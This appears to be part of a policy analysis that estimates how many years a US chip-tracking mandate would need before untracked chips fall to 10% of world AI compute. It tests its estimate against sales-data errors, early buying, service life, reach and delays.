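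In a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, Epoch AI examined possible bottlenecks to the growth of AI training through 2030 and judged that each could probably be overcome. But training uses only part of the world's chips, so this doesn't show that worldwide additions can keep growing 2.5-fold.

The slowing path therefore seems the most realistic of the three, though perhaps a little optimistic about 2027. Most slower alternatives based on spending or supply give a wait of about four to four and a half years. There is no sign of flat additions in the current accounts or order books.

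### Buying ahead of the deadline

A mandate announced in advance gives some customers a reason to buy early. Each chip they buy before the mandate takes effect is untracked and replaces one that would have been tracked in the mandate's first year.

Suppose buyers bring forward 10 million H100e from 2027 to 2026, a large rush equal to 40% of that year's expected sales. Sales then continue to grow 2.5-fold from the level they would have reached without the rush.

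| | No rush | Rush |
|---|---|---|
| Untracked compute on 1 January 2027 | 40 million H100e | 50 million H100e |
| Tracked compute added in 2027 | 62.5 million H100e | 52.5 million H100e |
| Total stock at the end of 2027 | 102.5 million H100e | 102.5 million H100e |
| Untracked share at the end of 2027 | 39% | 49% |
| Years to 10% | 2.5 | 2.7 |

The rush leaves the total unchanged and costs about three months. More generally,

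extra wait = ln(1 + b) ÷ ln g

where b is the compute brought forward as a fraction of the installed base, and g is the growth factor. Slower growth makes the same rush more costly. It would add about six months on the slowing path and four years on the flat path without retirement. With a six-year service life, the flat path would lose only about two months, because the extra chips would wear out with the rest.

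The clearest measured case of buying ahead of controls involves memory for AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory, worth about $1.4 billion, to Chinese customers in December 2024, before new US controls effectively closed that market. Huawei still depends partly on stockpiled foreign memory in 2026, so the stockpiling seems to have weakened the controls' effect for about two years.

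Chip sales before an earlier round of controls don't show a clear rush. Nvidia designed the H800 for China after the first US export rules, and the US government restricted it too in October 2023. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold 32,000 H800s in the second quarter of 2023, 57,000 in the third and 20,000 in the fourth. Sales of the H100, which US rules already barred from China, rose almost as fast before the ban, by 72% compared with 76% for the H800, so stockpiling may not explain the jump in H800 sales. Epoch AI's model spreads Nvidia's revenue over each quarter, so its estimates could easily miss a rush in the last few weeks before the ban.

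The memory shortage would also limit a worldwide rush to buy chips. Chipmakers can't produce many more at short notice, so early buyers would mostly have to outbid other customers. Large American cloud companies have little reason to pay extra for untracked chips, but smugglers do. Even if a rush barely raised the total number of untracked chips, more of them could end up with people who want to hide them.

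### Errors in the sales data

Every path above starts from Epoch AI's sales estimates, most of which could be too high or too low by a factor of about 1.5. That range applies to estimates for particular chips and quarters, so some of the errors should cancel in the total.

An error that affects every year equally does not change the date, and an error in one year changes it only slightly. If companies add 37.5 million H100e in 2026 instead of 25 million, the installed base is 52.5 million, but additions in later years are larger too, and the untracked share reaches 10% after 2.3 years. If they add only 16.7 million, it takes 2.6 years. The amount of untracked compute is much less certain than the date, ranging from 32 million to 52.5 million H100e in these two cases.

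Errors that grow or shrink over time matter more because they distort the growth rate. Suppose Epoch AI's model undercounts the newest chips by 15%, as it may have done with Blackwell, but counts chips from two years earlier correctly. True growth would then be 2.7-fold a year instead of the measured 2.5-fold, and the wait would be about two months shorter. Epoch AI has made larger revisions to its estimates for single chip designers, including the 36% increase for Google, but these have much less effect on the world total.

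Epoch AI calculates the component estimates from its chip counts, so they aren't an independent check on the sales data. Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that any error in those counts carries through. The component estimates do agree with several outside analysts' estimates, which is more reassuring.

### Ranking the assumptions

The base case has steady 2.5-fold growth, no retirement, full reach and no delay, with compute measured by peak 8-bit operations. Each row changes one assumption, and the rows are ordered from largest to smallest effect on the wait.

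| Change from the base case | Years to 10% | Years added or saved |
|---|---|---|
| Reach of 90% or less | never | no limit |
| Additions stay flat | 14.4 | +11.9 |
| Chips start to comply four years late | 6.5 | +4.0 |
| Counting chips instead of compute | 4.6 | +2.1 |
| Additions grow 1.5x a year | 4.3 | +1.8 |
| Reach of 92% | 4.2 | +1.7 |
| Chips start to comply one year late | 3.5 | +1.0 |
| Inference capacity, growing 3.3x a year | 1.9 | −0.6 |
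| Reach of 96% | 3.0 | +0.5 |
| Additions grow 3.3x a year | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| Three-year service life | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| Growth slows in steps to 1.2x | 2.9 | +0.4 |
| Buyers bring forward 10 million H100e | 2.7 | +0.2 |
| Five-year service life | 2.4 | −0.1 |

Most plausible errors in the assumptions would make the wait longer. Faster growth or earlier retirement would shorten it by about half a year at most, while several other changes would add more than a year. The 2.5-year estimate is therefore closer to a best case than to the middle of the range, unless the mandate also covers old chips. Registering all the chips that the five largest American owners already have would by itself shorten the wait by about 1.3 years.

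The ranking of assumptions depends on the base case. On the flat path, for example, a six-year service life cuts the wait by nine years and would rank near the top.

### Good luck and bad luck together

Several assumptions could be wrong at once, so the table below combines moderate changes into a favourable case, which shortens the wait, and an unfavourable case, which lengthens it. Both cases measure the wait from the end of 2026, when the law passes. In the unfavourable case, the mandate takes effect a year later, and buyers use that year to bring forward purchases of 10 million H100e from 2028.

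| | Favourable | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in additions | 3.3x | 1.5x |
| Service life | 5 years | 6 years |
| Reach | 100% | 95% |
| Delay | none | 1 year |
| Compute bought ahead | none | 10 million H100e |
| Years to 10% | 2.0 | 6.1 |
| Untracked compute at that point | 39 million H100e | 81 million H100e |

The mandate would cover most AI compute only about six months sooner in the favourable case than in the base case, but not until early 2033 in the unfavourable case. The unfavourable growth rate isn't especially pessimistic, because compute additions would also grow about 1.45-fold a year on average if spending followed the analysts' forecast through 2030.

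If no chips were retired, the unfavourable case would take 7.7 years. Retirement matters in this case because slower growth and gaps in the mandate's reach let old chips keep a substantial share of compute for longer.

Service life also limits the wait. Once every chip sold before tracking began has left service, the only untracked chips are newer ones that the mandate missed. If the mandate reaches more than 90% of new compute, the untracked share must fall to 10% within the delay plus one service life, however slowly the industry grows. With a one-year delay and a six-year life, that is seven years. A few chips will outlast the average, so this limit is not quite strict.

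### Errors that waiting won't fix

The mandate's reach can determine whether the untracked share of compute ever falls to 10%, while growth, service life, delay and buying ahead affect when it does. If the mandate reaches less than 90% of new chips, the untracked share levels off above 10%, and faster growth only gets it to that level sooner.

If the world's compute stops growing, hoarded chips can also keep the untracked share above a fixed minimum. On the flat path with a six-year life, the total stock settles at 150 million H100e. If owners kept 4 million of the original untracked chips running indefinitely, the untracked share would never fall below about 2.7%. In a growing stock, the share made up of those chips would keep falling.

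The two most important assumptions are also connected, because the mandate's reach depends partly on how fast American chip production grows. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030. That would be less than 2% of the compute added worldwide that year if additions grow 2.5-fold a year until then, roughly 5% to 8% on the slowing path, and roughly 10% to 15% if spending follows the analysts' forecast. In that last case, a US mandate would reach at most 90% of new compute, and untracked chips might never fall to 10% of the total.
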